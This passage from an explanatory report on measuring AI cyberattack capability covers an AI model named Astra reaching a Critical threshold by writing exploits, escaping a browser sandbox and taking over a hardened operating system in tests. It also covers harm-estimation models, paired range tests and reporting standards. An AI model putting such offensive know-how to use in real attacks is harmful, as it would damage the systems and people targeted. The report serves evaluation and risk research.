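The threshold is about what a model can do, so verified successes can show that a model has reached it, but showing that a model hasn't reached it requires an argument that the model lacks the ability. There is a large area of uncertainty between the two, and OpenAI placed Astra there in August 2026 when it said that it could not "rule out" the Critical level. It had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the lower High level. OpenAI could no longer argue convincingly that Astra was below the Critical threshold, but it didn't claim that Astra had met it. It delayed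 parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its protections.

On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold, three months before AISI published the Zero Energy results. Its main evidence came from tests on software products, not networks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws. OpenAI suspected Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, a browser's JavaScript engine. During that test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert-led assessments, Astra broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox to run commands on the computer, and went from an ordinary account to full control of a hardened operating system.

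These are strong successes for the first condition, but that condition excludes human intervention, and OpenAI doesn't explain in its announcement what the experts contributed. The condition also doesn't specify how many systems count as "many". The second condition concerns a complete attack, which tests of single products can't show.

Astra's failure against fully hardened targets in Irregular's tests doesn't refute OpenAI's conclusion, because a verified success in another test still counts. The two companies may also mean different things by "hardened". A threshold would be easier to check if it specified a minimum set of protections, such as an active browser sandbox, current updates and a security team on duty.

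Evaluators may declare the threshold met too early if they accept an easy range as hardened, and they may wrongly conclude that a model is safe if it fails on a range harder than many critical systems. A developer therefore needs targets at least as hard as the threshold describes to show that a model has reached it, and easier targets to show that it hasn't.

### From scores to estimates of harm

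A capability threshold doesn't measure how much harm a model is likely to cause. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to estimate that harm from test scores. The project, led by the organisation SaferAI, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack. In simplified form, each model calculates

$$\text{annual harm} = \text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times P(\text{success}) \times \text{damage per success}.$$

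Murray and colleagues asked nine security experts how each of these factors would change if AI reached a given score on Cybench or BountyBench, another hacking benchmark. The experts gave estimates for one kind of attack, discussed their disagreements, and then estimated again. The researchers also asked language models to play the experts for all nine kinds of attack. They then ran simulations that drew many values from the estimates to produce a distribution of possible harm instead of a single number.

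The models estimated that the AI of the time increased harm in seven of the nine cases. But the experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, attempts and losses than about the chance of success, and they disagreed more when the benchmark tasks were harder. The simulated experts' estimates of harm were lower and less uncertain. Murray and colleagues advised against basing decisions on the exact figures.

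A range result could improve the estimate of $P(\text{success})$, because a range is closer to a complete attack than a puzzle is. But it gives little information about the other three factors, so a correct upper bound on the success rate is not an upper bound on harm. Suppose 100 groups each make ten attempts a year, succeed 5% of the time and cause $1 million of damage per success. The expected harm is $50 million a year. If AI let each group make 50 attempts, the expected harm would rise to $250 million even if the success rate stayed at 5%.

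Goemans and colleagues avoided numerical risk thresholds because they thought the numbers would suggest a rigour that didn't yet exist. Murray and colleagues argued that publishing numbers helps experts find exactly where they disagree. Both positions are reasonable, and the choice between them depends on how the numbers will be used. An uncertain estimate can help researchers identify the most valuable measurement to make next, even if it isn't good enough for deciding whether to release a model.

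Rodriguez and colleagues proposed looking instead at the time, effort and expertise that attacks require. They used more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks to help choose seven typical attack patterns, then looked for the stages that demanded the most from human attackers. A model that makes one of those stages much easier could increase the number of attacks even if it can't complete one alone, and a full-solve rate would not capture that danger.

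### Changing one thing at a time

Paired tests would replace some of the guesses in these calculations with measurements. In a paired test, evaluators run the same model on two versions of a range that differ in only one respect, such as whether there are defenders. Liu and colleagues' hint levels are one example, and AISI's planned inside and outside starting positions for Zero Energy would be another.

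The US Department of Energy has built this idea into Stormbreaker, a testing tool intended for utilities, laboratories and others. Users can change the instructions, tools or environment and measure the effect, or make a scenario steadily harder until the model fails. The second method would be useful for ranges such as Zero Energy, where two models with perfect solve rates may still differ widely in ability.

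Smaller effects take more runs to detect. If defenders cut the odds of success to an eighth, from a 60% success rate to 16%, about 18 runs of each version give an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. If they only halve the odds, to a 43% success rate, evaluators need about 133 runs of each. At $85 a run, the second comparison would cost almost $23,000. AISI has released a tool called optstop that could save some of this money. It keeps testing where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimate is precise or stable enough.

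To learn whether effects multiply, evaluators would have to test features in combination rather than one at a time. Three features that can each be on or off, such as defenders, simulated users and internet access, give eight versions of the range. With 18 runs of each version, or 144 in total, every feature is present in 72 runs and absent in 72. If evaluators instead divided the same 144 runs equally among a basic version and three versions with one added feature each, they would compare 36 runs with 36 for each feature. The eight-version test also shows whether, for instance, internet access helps the agent less when defenders are watching, although detecting such differences reliably would take more runs.

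A paired test measures only the effect of a feature as the designers built it, so a test with an unrealistic defender will still give a misleading result.

### What a report should state

Readers can judge a result only if the report states what quantity the result is meant to estimate and for which class of real networks. If a report calls a score a lower bound without naming the quantity, readers may take it as a lower bound on the success rate in the field.

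The report should also describe the starting position, tools, instructions, budget and safeguards, and any messages people sent during the run, even a plain "continue". It should say whether the model was still making progress when the budget ran out.

Readers need the outcome of every run, including refusals and technical faults. The software that runs AgentCyberRange records whether each run ended in success, a timeout, a login failure or an exhausted step limit, which helps Liu and colleagues separate the agent's failures from faults in the test. Reviewers need the transcripts for the details, and AISI has released Transect, a tool that helps them follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the record.

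The known differences from the target class should come with a direction and, if possible, a size, and the report should say whether the size is measured or guessed. For the first Claude Mythos Preview result on The Last Ones, such a report might read as follows:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What did the model do? | It took over an undefended network of about 20 machines from a foothold in 3 of 10 runs |
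| What is its success rate on this range? | Between 7% and 65%, with a budget of 100 million tokens |
| Could it do better on this range? | Probably, because it was still making progress at the limit |
| How often would it succeed against small firms without security staff? | Unknown: the planted path makes the result too high, and the missing users and old servers make it too low |
| How often would it succeed against firms with a capable security team? | Probably less often than on the range, by an unmeasured amount |
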